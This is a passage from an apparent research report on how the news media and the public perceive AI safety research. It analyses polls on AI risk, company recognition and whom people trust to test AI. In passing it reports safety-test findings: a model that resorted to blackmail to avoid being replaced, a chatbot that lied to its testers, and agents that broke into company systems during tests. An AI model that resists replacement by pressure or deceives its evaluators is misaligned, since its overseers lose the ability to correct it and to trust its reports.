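Carma found a more positive tone than the other studies, rating 57% of coverage in 2025 as positive. Its sample included many more countries, and the positive coverage clustered around model launches, conferences and large investments. The studies' findings could all be accurate for the outlets and years they covered, especially as North American coverage tends to be more cautious than coverage elsewhere.

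None of this shows whether reporters rely too heavily on companies, because tone and sourcing can vary independently. A story about a company's system card that reports blackmail in a test may be negative even if every source works for the company. The New York Times could also quote many critics without quoting a safety researcher. Magalhães wanted more space for people who call for "radical resistance" to the way companies develop AI. That group would probably not include an evaluator who tests models so that companies can release them more safely.

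### Whether the loudest voices represent the field

In Carma's count, Altman and Musk, who have both warned about extinction, together received 60% of the attention given to AI leaders. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that a few powerful people dominate the debate and that most researchers have other concerns.

They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online to take a survey in June and July 2024. The final sample was 4,260, or about 4% of those invited. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations. The survey asked them, in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers then sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, with up to three labels each:

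| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |

The last three labels together covered at most 9% of answers. More of these researchers worried about hype than about existential risk, and 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

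This is good evidence that AI researchers as a group don't share the executives' emphasis on extinction, but weaker evidence that they reject the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening. The survey also predates the spread of AI agents, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

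O'Donovan and colleagues contrast their result with the prominence of existential risk in the media. The news counts don't support that contrast very well. Existential risk appeared in about 7% of articles that described AI's harms, so reporters and researchers both mentioned it rarely and gave much more attention to misuse, deception and jobs. The percentages for articles and researchers aren't strictly comparable, since an article can list many harms and each researcher had to choose one. Prominence also depends on placement as well as the number of articles. An extinction warning from a famous executive may lead the front page, while twenty articles about privacy appear further inside.

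The survey also can't show whether the news represents safety researchers fairly, because most respondents don't do safety research. They included scientists who apply AI to other fields and social scientists who study it. Their answers can show what worries AI researchers as a whole, but they are a poor guide to what safety researchers have found. Reporters who followed the survey report's recommendation to seek out a wider range of AI researchers might quote safety researchers less often than they do now.

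### A count of safety research in the news

No published content analysis appears to treat AI safety research as its own subject. Anthis and colleagues note that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still a small field. Lee and Park (2026) come fairly close in *Framing Generative AI*. They recorded whom articles in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal presented as responsible for creating and for solving the ethical problems of generative AI. The articles presented society as responsible more often than individuals. The next step would be to record whether articles mention people already working on solutions and what those people have found.

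A study that did this would need a clear rule for what to include. An article should count only if it reports a result of the research. A story about METR's measurements would qualify, and so would one about a blackmail test in a system card. An executive's prediction of extinction wouldn't, and neither would a lawsuit over a chatbot, unless the article also described research. For each article that qualified, two people would separately record:

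- who produced the result: a frontier company, an independent group or both
- whether the headline, the text or neither named them
- what prompted the story, such as a product launch, a new paper or an accident
- whether it quoted anyone who neither built the model nor ran the test
- whether it gave the conditions of the test

The sample would have to be large because such articles are probably rare. If 1% of AI articles report a safety result, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and an estimate of the share that came from companies could be off by 10 percentage points either way. A sample of 40,000 would contain about 400 and halve the margin of error. The sample should include newspapers with paywalls, local outlets and broadcasters, and it should cover 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests.

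A language model could do the first sort, but people would have to check its work. If it caught 90% of the 400 real cases and wrongly picked out 2% of the other 39,600 articles, it would select 360 real cases and 792 mistakes, so more than two-thirds of its selection would be wrong. People could read all 1,152 articles in a few weeks. They would also need to read a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate how many real cases the model had missed.

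Even this wouldn't show which results newsrooms had passed over. To learn that, the researchers would also have to take a few hundred equally important results from companies and independent groups and search the news for each one.

If newsrooms covered 30 of 100 company results and 10 of 100 results from independent groups, that would be strong evidence that coverage favours the companies. If they covered only three from each group, favouritism couldn't be the main problem, and difficulty conveying the research would become a more likely explanation. If they covered 30 from each but seldom named the researchers, the public could be hearing about the findings without learning that the field exists.

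## What surveys show the public knows

Pollsters have asked Americans how they feel about AI, including how worried they are, much more often than what they know about it. The few tests of knowledge cover what AI can do or which companies make it, so surveys offer only indirect evidence of how aware people are of AI safety research.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) gives the latest result from a series of surveys that began in December 2022. The Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. The Observatory counts people as aware if they list AI or something similar, such as robots or computers, but not if they list only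 "technology".

| Survey | Share who listed AI | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margins are for the difference between two random samples of 300 people, the size the Observatory uses. For the latest rise, the calculation is:

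1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.072

The 10-point rise is larger than its margin of error of 7.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 is well within its margin of error, so awareness may not have grown at all that year. Over the whole period the share grew almost fivefold, far more than sampling error could explain.

The post's full title adds that "the curve is steepening", which is much less certain. Between April 2024 and December 2025, the share rose by about 0.45 percentage points a month. If the last two surveys were nine months apart, it then rose by about 1.1 points a month. The difference between those rates has a margin of error of about 1 point a month, so awareness could have been growing steadily since 2024. The Observatory calls the steepening more speculative than the rise itself. It suspects that faster AI progress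 and the summer's reports of rogue AI agents raised awareness, but two surveys can't separate those causes from other events between them.

The Observatory uses opt-in samples recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Such samples can give misleading results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

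Careless clicking can inflate an answer like that, but people are unlikely to type "AI" into an empty box by accident. A more likely problem here is that people who do paid tasks online hear more about AI than other people do. This would push up every result in the series, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The Observatory put the 34% figure in its headline, but warns that it isn't "a very meaningful number" by itself and that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

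The group also wants the number to rise, because it thinks awareness makes regulation more likely. When the share was 24%, Otto, who wrote up that survey, told readers "We're not there yet", meaning that most people probably wouldn't support rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction. This preference doesn't make the results wrong, but it could influence judgments such as whether the answer "machines taking over" counts as AI. Outsiders could check those judgments, since the Observatory invites people interested in the data to get in touch.

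Even a perfect version of the question would measure only whether people place AI among their top three threats. Someone who fears AI but fears nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more would count as unaware, while someone who lists AI third, after an asteroid and a supervolcano, would count as aware even if they had never worried about it.

### What happens when the pollster names the danger

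Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The combined 73% is more than double the Observatory's 34%.

Both figures can be right. Quinnipiac mentioned the danger in its question and didn't ask people to choose between AI and other threats, such as nuclear war. It also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. When Jain's pollsters asked registered voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 27% said it was. Someone could reasonably be concerned about a danger, think it unlikely and forget to mention it when asked to list threats.

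Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. People chose humans over AI agents by 52% to 33%. The question made them choose between two fears that many of them probably have at once, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans worry about AI acting by itself. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

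The CBS result suggests that the public shares the concerns of alignment researchers, while the Quinnipiac result suggests that it cares more about misuse. Safety researchers work on both problems, so neither result implies that the public disagrees with the field.

Roser compared five recent American surveys, all using probability samples, to see how much the wording of general questions about AI matters. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to choose between AI doing more harm and more good in their daily lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. The pessimists' share was about the same in both polls, but the optimists' share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A middle answer seems to attract many people who would otherwise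 give a mildly positive one, although the two questions also differ in subject.

Every survey in Roser's comparison found more people negative than positive, so the direction of opinion doesn't depend on the wording. Pew's series suggests that opinion has worsened, from about two concerned people for every excited one in 2021 to more than five now. Pew changed the introduction to its question during that time but reports the results as a single trend.

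Question wording may also affect how partisan the worry looks. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. The polls also differ in date and sampling method, but perhaps Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to be uneasy, and Democrats are more likely to be alarmed.

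### What people mean by an unsafe AI

Open-ended questions show more clearly what people worry about. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, those who rate the risks as high most often cite the erosion of human skills and connections. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in public opinion of AI, but these answers do little to promote its products.

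The word "safe" may cause confusion. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans didn't trust AI to be safe, mainly because it gives inaccurate information, bad actors can misuse it and nobody controls it enough. Safety researchers study misuse, and much of their work concerns control. But people who worry most about inaccuracy might think "AI safety research" means checking chatbots' facts.

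Few Americans think first of science fiction when asked about AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of a type. Robots also accounted for 8% of responses in the metaphor survey by Cheng and colleagues, which ended in August 2024. Most people now seem to think of AI as a product they can use, which should make findings about chatbots easier to explain than findings about AI takeovers.

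### How much people know about AI

In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 78% of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and only 4% nothing at all.

How well people say they understand AI depends on the answers a poll offers. In March 2025, CBS News (2025) asked whether people had a good understanding of what AI is, with only two possible answers, and 67% said they did. A few weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four levels of knowledge, and 47% said they knew a great deal or a good amount. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated the question the following March, the share was 45%. People felt no better informed after a year of heavy news coverage, which may mean that they had learned little or that they had become more aware of how much there was to know.

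Tests are better than self-ratings, and there is one fairly detailed test. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI as well as grading companies, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults from that autumn. Participants went through 16 abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. The survey sorted them by how many they got right:

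| Correct answers out of 16 | Label | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 | High | 24% |
| 8–11 | Moderate | 61% |
| 0–7 | Low | 15% |

Bryson Gillette describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can take action to avoid being shut down.

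The questions about deception and shutdown come closest of any in these surveys to measuring awareness of research, because much of the evidence for both abilities comes from safety tests. Anthropic's blackmail test, in which Claude tried to prevent its own replacement, had been in the news four months earlier. But someone could also answer both questions correctly from films such as *The Terminator*, without knowing that researchers had tested anything. So even the share who answered correctly probably overstates how many people had learned something from the research.

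The test also casts doubt on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Among high scorers, 45% said they had a basic understanding of AI and 35% a working knowledge, nearly the same as the 42% and 31% among moderate scorers. People under 55 were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, yet nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and the low scorers were disproportionately young. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge tended to hold views similar to the low scorers' views.

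Either overconfidence or carelessness could explain this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly and may also claim to be an expert. Some of Bryson Gillette's participants came from an online panel, so the low-scoring group may include people who knew a fair amount but didn't read the questions.

High scorers were also more worried. Asked about AI far more capable than humans, 79% of them called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, compared with 65% of moderate scorers and 48% of low scorers. Knowledge may not explain all of this gap, because people earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and resist shutdown, and those who already fear AI are more likely to believe that. A fairer comparison would leave those two abilities out of the score to check whether the gap remains.

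### Which names people recognise

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of. The list had ten real companies and an invented one, Moros. 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a reassuringly low figure for an opt-in panel. At least 92% recognised each of the older technology giants, with Google and Amazon each at 96%.

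Fewer people recognized the companies best known for AI, and recognition of them varied more between groups. The gaps below are in percentage points, and some are approximate.

| Company | Had heard of it | Men over women | Democrats over Republicans | Postgraduates over high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 8.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nvidia | 54% | 25.5 | 7 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 47% | 12 | 20 | 26 |
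| DeepSeek | 42% | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| xAI | 15% | 12 | No substantial gap | 12 |

More than half of voters had not heard of Anthropic, even though it had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon for weeks. The dispute may have made the company better known, and may be one reason for the large gap between the parties. In April, Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50% of adults weren't familiar with Anthropic's chief executive, even though the question named the company beside him. Another 24% had no view of him, and some of them may not have known him either. Anthropic was still well known enough to be included in an annual poll of the 100 most visible American brands, where it ranked 15th for reputation, Axios (2026) reported in May.

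OpenAI received more than five times as much news coverage as Anthropic in Carma's count for 2025, but only about one and a half times as many voters had heard of it. Part of the reason for the smaller gap in recognition is that recognition can't exceed 100%, and OpenAI's was already 74%. Anthropic also got much more attention in early 2026, after Carma's count had ended. OpenAI leads in both coverage and recognition, as agenda-setting would predict, but people may also know it because they use ChatGPT. Alvarez and colleagues didn't ask how people had heard of each company.

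Someone may know Anthropic as the maker of Claude, as the Pentagon's opponent or as a stock to buy, without knowing that it employs people to look for deception in its models. The survey didn't ask about the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Only 15% of voters had heard of xAI, even though it belonged to Elon Musk, one of the most famous people in the country. The evaluators have no famous owner and sell nothing to the public, so they are probably less well known than xAI.

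Adding organizations such as METR to the survey's list would be cheap. If 4% of a random sample of this size had heard of METR, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points, small enough to distinguish real recognition from the 1.8% who claimed to know Moros, an invented name. Recognition of government bodies would be harder to measure because their names describe what they do. Many people would feel they had heard of an "AI Security Institute" whether or not they had, so the invented name would have to sound equally official.

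In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Some of these supporters may not know that several organisations already test AI systems.

### What AI researchers know about safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to test whether they knew the basic ideas of AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Two-thirds of the experts were academics, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About one in six worked in industry, and ten were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

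| Idea | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
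| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% |

All the experts were at least a little familiar with machine learning algorithms, but only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition well or a fair amount. According to the paper's abstract, 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

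A third of the AI experts surveyed appeared to know almost nothing about the alignment problem, so the public can hardly be expected to know more. But the figures may understate what the experts knew, because the survey measured vocabulary at least as much as understanding. Many of the 43% who didn't know the term "empirical risk minimisation" were probably doing it at work, since it means minimising a model's average error on training data, which is how models are usually trained. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting this.

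Field's survey also favoured older, theoretical ideas. It left out tests of dangerous capabilities, as well as interpretability, which had more papers than any other kind of safety research mentioned in the LessWrong analysis. Experts might have done much better on those topics. On the other hand, only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. Safety's share of conference papers has grown since the survey, so researchers may now know more.

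Field found that experts who knew the terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and as many as ten of them could have been safety researchers, who chose their careers partly because they were already worried.

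The survey also included a small experiment. Participants read one of four short texts, three of which were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary WIRED article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. The result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments, although reading a few pages is a weak test of how years in a field might affect someone's views.

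Like the public, these experts were much more aware of the risk than of the research. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Other countries and missing questions

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, January 2025) reviews surveys from North America and Europe, mostly from the United States and Britain, and describes the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries, so American surveys don't show how worried people are elsewhere. A country could also have little fear of AI and high awareness of safety research, for example if its government ran a well-known testing institute.

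Dreksler and colleagues also found few good surveys that repeat the same questions over time. They drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, but it stops in 2023, before most people had heard of AI agents.

None of the surveys described here asked people whether they had heard of alignment research, or asked them to name an organisation that tests AI for dangers or say who had produced a safety finding. A pollster could fill much of this gap with two questions. The first would describe a real test result and an equally plausible invented one, and ask whether people had heard of each.

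Suppose that 50% said they had heard of the real result and 30% said they had heard of the invented one. If people who didn't know the real result claimed to know it at the same 30% rate, the share who truly knew it would be:

(0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.29

The second question would ask whether an AI company, a university, a government body, a nonprofit or somebody else had found the result, with "don't know" as an option. If only one in ten of the 29% really knew, about 3% of the public would know both the finding and its source. Denise, who has seen the video about the chatbot that lied to its testers but doesn't know who found the result, would count only towards the 29%.

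## Whom people trust to judge AI safety

People can have views on who should test AI without having heard of any AI evaluator. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey that asked Americans who should run safety tests on AI systems before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and the companies themselves by 37%. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious interest in making the public sound cautious.

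Those shares add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. Someone who chose "each company" may have wanted the company to test its own model first and outsiders to check the work. Since 72% chose independent experts, at most 28% wanted tests without them.

Support for experts seems half as high in another poll, from summer 2026, in which CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 who should set the rules for AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* reports that 40% chose the federal government, 36% an independent expert body and 8% no regulation. In the Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust*, Lahiri (2026) wrote that "only" 36% wanted the expert body, without mentioning the 40% who chose the government or the respondents' ages.

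The CNBC poll asked about writing rules, a more political job than testing, and its figures suggest that each person could give only one answer. A young woman who wanted Congress to write the rules and outside experts to run the tests would be counted as choosing Congress over the experts in the CNBC poll, but as supporting the experts in Gallup's. Gallup also asked who should write the rules, and 54% wanted the government to write them, 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own.

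### A two-to-one lead with most people undecided

In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes this result in a heading as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic.

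The article's text leaves out the largest group, the 56% who said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a summary from two weeks later, gives that figure. The heading "Most Americans don't know whom to trust on an AI model's safety" would have been equally accurate.

Of the roughly 740 people who picked a side, 68% picked the government, a lead too large to be sampling error. But only people who felt they knew about the dispute were counted, and the 56% who didn't might have split differently.

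Many of the undecided had a view about such disputes in general. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% said the government, 16% said the companies, and only 35% were unsure. But that question was about authority, and someone may think a company's engineers understand a model better than any official does and still want the official to decide, because voters can remove the people who appoint officials.

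The choice between Anthropic and the government was also uneven, because everyone has heard of the US government, but only 47% of voters in the March survey by Alvarez and colleagues had heard of Anthropic. Verasight offered no third option, although 89% of the same respondents supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Many of them would probably have preferred an independent reviewer to either Anthropic or the government.

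The 89% may overstate support for third-party review, because the published answers run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100%, leaving no room for "not sure". People who had no opinion about the dispute over the model probably had no firm opinion about third-party review either, and "support" is the easy answer when a proposal sounds sensible. But 53% strongly supported the review, so a majority would remain even if everyone who answered only "support" was guessing.

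Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry:

| What the proposals are mainly for | Share |
|---|---|
| Benefiting the companies | 43% |
| Both equally | 15% |
| Protecting the public | 9% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

This is the regulatory capture argument, and far more people accept it than reject it. The wording may have increased agreement, because the first answer explained that companies would benefit by shaping the rules in their favour. That explanation could have persuaded people who had never thought about regulatory capture.

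Fewer people were unsure about the companies' motives (33%) than about whom to trust on the model (56%). This makes sense, because anyone who knows that a proposal comes from a company can guess at its motives, but people need some knowledge of a model to judge a dispute over it. People can therefore become suspicious of the companies without knowing anything about the research. However, the question about motives concerned proposals for regulation, so a person could think that Anthropic lobbies for its own benefit and still believe its account of the blackmail test.

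### The government as judge

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a survey of 1,048 American adults that the polling firm Morning Consult ran in May, a month before Verasight's. The firm asked which people and organisations could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and scored each by subtracting the share of respondents who said no from the share who said yes. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, the lowest of the 16 on the list. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero.

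The two results are compatible if people judge an institution by the job it is doing. Morning Consult asked about using AI, which a government can do to watch its citizens or fight wars. Verasight asked about checking a company's product, which governments already do with medicines and aircraft. A person might reasonably fear the government's use of AI but still prefer that the government, rather than the manufacturer, inspect AI products.

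Part of the difference may also come from naming a company. The best historical baseline is a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked people how much confidence they had in various institutions to manage AI in the best interests of the public. They found that 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", compared with 26% for the federal government. But each company the survey named, such as Google or Apple, scored lower than "tech companies" in general. Verasight named Anthropic, which probably made trust in companies look lower than a question about "AI companies" would have.

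Each participant in 2018 rated five institutions chosen at random from a list of 15, so about 670 people rated each institution, for a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The companies' 15-point lead over the government was therefore too large to be sampling error. It is hard to say whether that lead has since reversed, because nobody seems to have repeated the question. Verasight's result suggests that it has, while Morning Consult's suggests that little has changed.

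Party loyalty also affects how people see the government as a judge of AI safety. In Verasight's survey, Republicans were the group most inclined to accept the judgement of the government, which was led by a Republican president. They preferred it to Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Democrats also preferred the government, despite their opposition to the president. However, Democrats were more likely to want regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

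People want more AI regulation from a government they don't trust. Yet *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a national survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Zhang and Dafoe cite earlier research from outside AI which suggests that people prefer regulation when they trust the government more than they trust large companies. So someone with little faith in officials may still want them to inspect AI models if she has even less faith in the companies.

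### Companies and their leaders

The most recent figure is from a Pew Research Center survey in November 2026, in which 33% of Americans had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). The question covered leaders of technology companies in general, including people who have nothing to do with AI models.

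In September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The headline of International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported that nearly three in four "say" the firms aren't doing enough. This is slightly different, since people can worry that companies have done too little without claiming that they have. The same poll found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown that month, so most of the public seems to have agreed with a proposal from people it doesn't trust.

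British opinion looks similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons dislike the largest AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* In December 2025, YouGov found no business sector whose use of AI more Britons trusted than distrusted. That month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found that 44% of Britons trusted tech companies and 89% supported an independent AI regulator (*Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies*, 2025).

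A general distrust score reveals little about how dangerous people think a product is. Morning Consult ranks 198 kinds of brand by distrust among people who have heard of them. Tobacco came first and AI came tenth, just below prescription medicines and hard seltzer, a fizzy alcoholic drink. Americans probably don't consider hard seltzer and frontier AI about equally dangerous, so the score must partly reflect dislike, unfamiliarity or bad experiences with a product.

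The response options affect these results even more than the subject of the question does. The table compares several questions, and its last column shows the share of respondents who gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer.

| Source | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot, Lahiri | Trust Satya Nadella of Microsoft to act responsibly on AI (ages 18–34) | 35% | 65% | 0% |
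| TechSpot, Lahiri | Trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic to act responsibly on AI (ages 18–34) | 24% | About 75% | About 0% |
| Laughlin | Trust OpenAI to do the right thing | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Laughlin | Trust Anthropic to do the right thing | 17% | 9% | 73% |
| Laughlin | Leaders of AI companies are trustworthy, or are not | 12% | 28% | At least 60% |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to be very widely distrusted, but more people trusted the company than distrusted it. The young adults in the CNBC poll may well be more hostile than the general public. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled this year, especially among young adults, who had also become more sceptical of how businesses use it. But most of the difference must come from the lack of a "don't know" option in the CNBC poll. Half of American adults weren't familiar with Amodei in April, and people who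 have never heard of him are unlikely to say they trust him.

For the same reason, the CNBC poll is weak evidence that Anthropic's reputation for caution has backfired. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were each trusted by between 29% and 31% of respondents, more than Amodei, but they are also much more famous. Among people who had an opinion in Morning Consult's survey, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI. The difference is modest, and the people with an opinion of Anthropic may not be like those with an opinion of OpenAI.

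Morning Consult asked about safety more directly by showing people a list of statements about AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the potential harms of their products, and 13% agreed that they are upfront about limitations and risks. But people agreed with few statements of any kind. Even the most popular positive statement, that the companies make information easier to find, got 31%. The 87% who didn't agree that the companies are sincere therefore don't necessarily think they are insincere.

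A third of people (33%) agreed with one complaint on the list, that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Critics who see safety warnings as marketing make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate the danger to look powerful. The list had no statement about exaggeration, so the results don't show which complaint is more common. Someone could also hold both views, thinking that companies exaggerate distant dangers and hide present ones.

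People's reasons for distrusting AI companies should affect how they respond to a test result. Someone who thinks companies hide problems has good reason to believe a company that reports one, because they would expect the company to hide it. Denise, who thought the system card sounded like showing off, discounts the same report. A question about "trust in AI companies" would count both as distrustful, although only the first would believe the finding.

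### Whether safety researchers count as AI scientists

In surveys, people usually trust scientists much more than executives, but they trust AI scientists less than other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study published in the journal PNAS Nexus in June 2025. Dror Walter of Georgia State University and three colleagues asked a national probability sample of Americans about scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. The questions covered five qualities: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society.

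People saw AI scientists more negatively than the other two groups, mainly because they seemed less prudent. Many people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The researchers wondered whether people were uncomfortable with AI just because it was new. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, while AI became much more common in daily life, but a year is a short time to test that explanation.

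The study also found that Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about AI science than about climate science or science in general. Walter said that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". The parties have since shown signs of diverging, at least in their attitudes to AI brands. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' average net trust in ten leading brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

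Participants in the study were asked about AI scientists as a single group, so the results can't show how people see those who work on safety. The public's complaint is that AI scientists cause consequences they didn't intend. In principle, safety researchers have a good claim to be exempt from this criticism, because much of their work is looking for such consequences.

But people can only make that exception if they know the inspectors exist. To someone who doesn't know about AI safety research, the person who trained a model and the person who caught it deceiving its testers are both "AI scientists". She may even blame the second person more, since that person's name appears next to the bad news.

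Zhang and Dafoe discuss a discouraging precedent, genetically modified food. Scientists were among the most trusted groups in America, and their consensus was that the food was safe to eat. Yet only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well, and the public believed these scientists cared more about their industry than about the public. General respect for science did not extend to a subject where people saw companies behind the scientists. AI safety research has the same problem, because some of its best-known work comes from inside AI companies.

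University researchers do fairly well when pollsters ask about them separately from companies. In the 2018 survey, 50% of people had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, effectively tied for first place with the US military at 49%. Tech companies got 44%. But 50% was low for scientists. Zhang and Dafoe mention a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority had confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The two surveys asked different questions, but people may have trusted AI scientists less than other scientists years before chatbots became popular.

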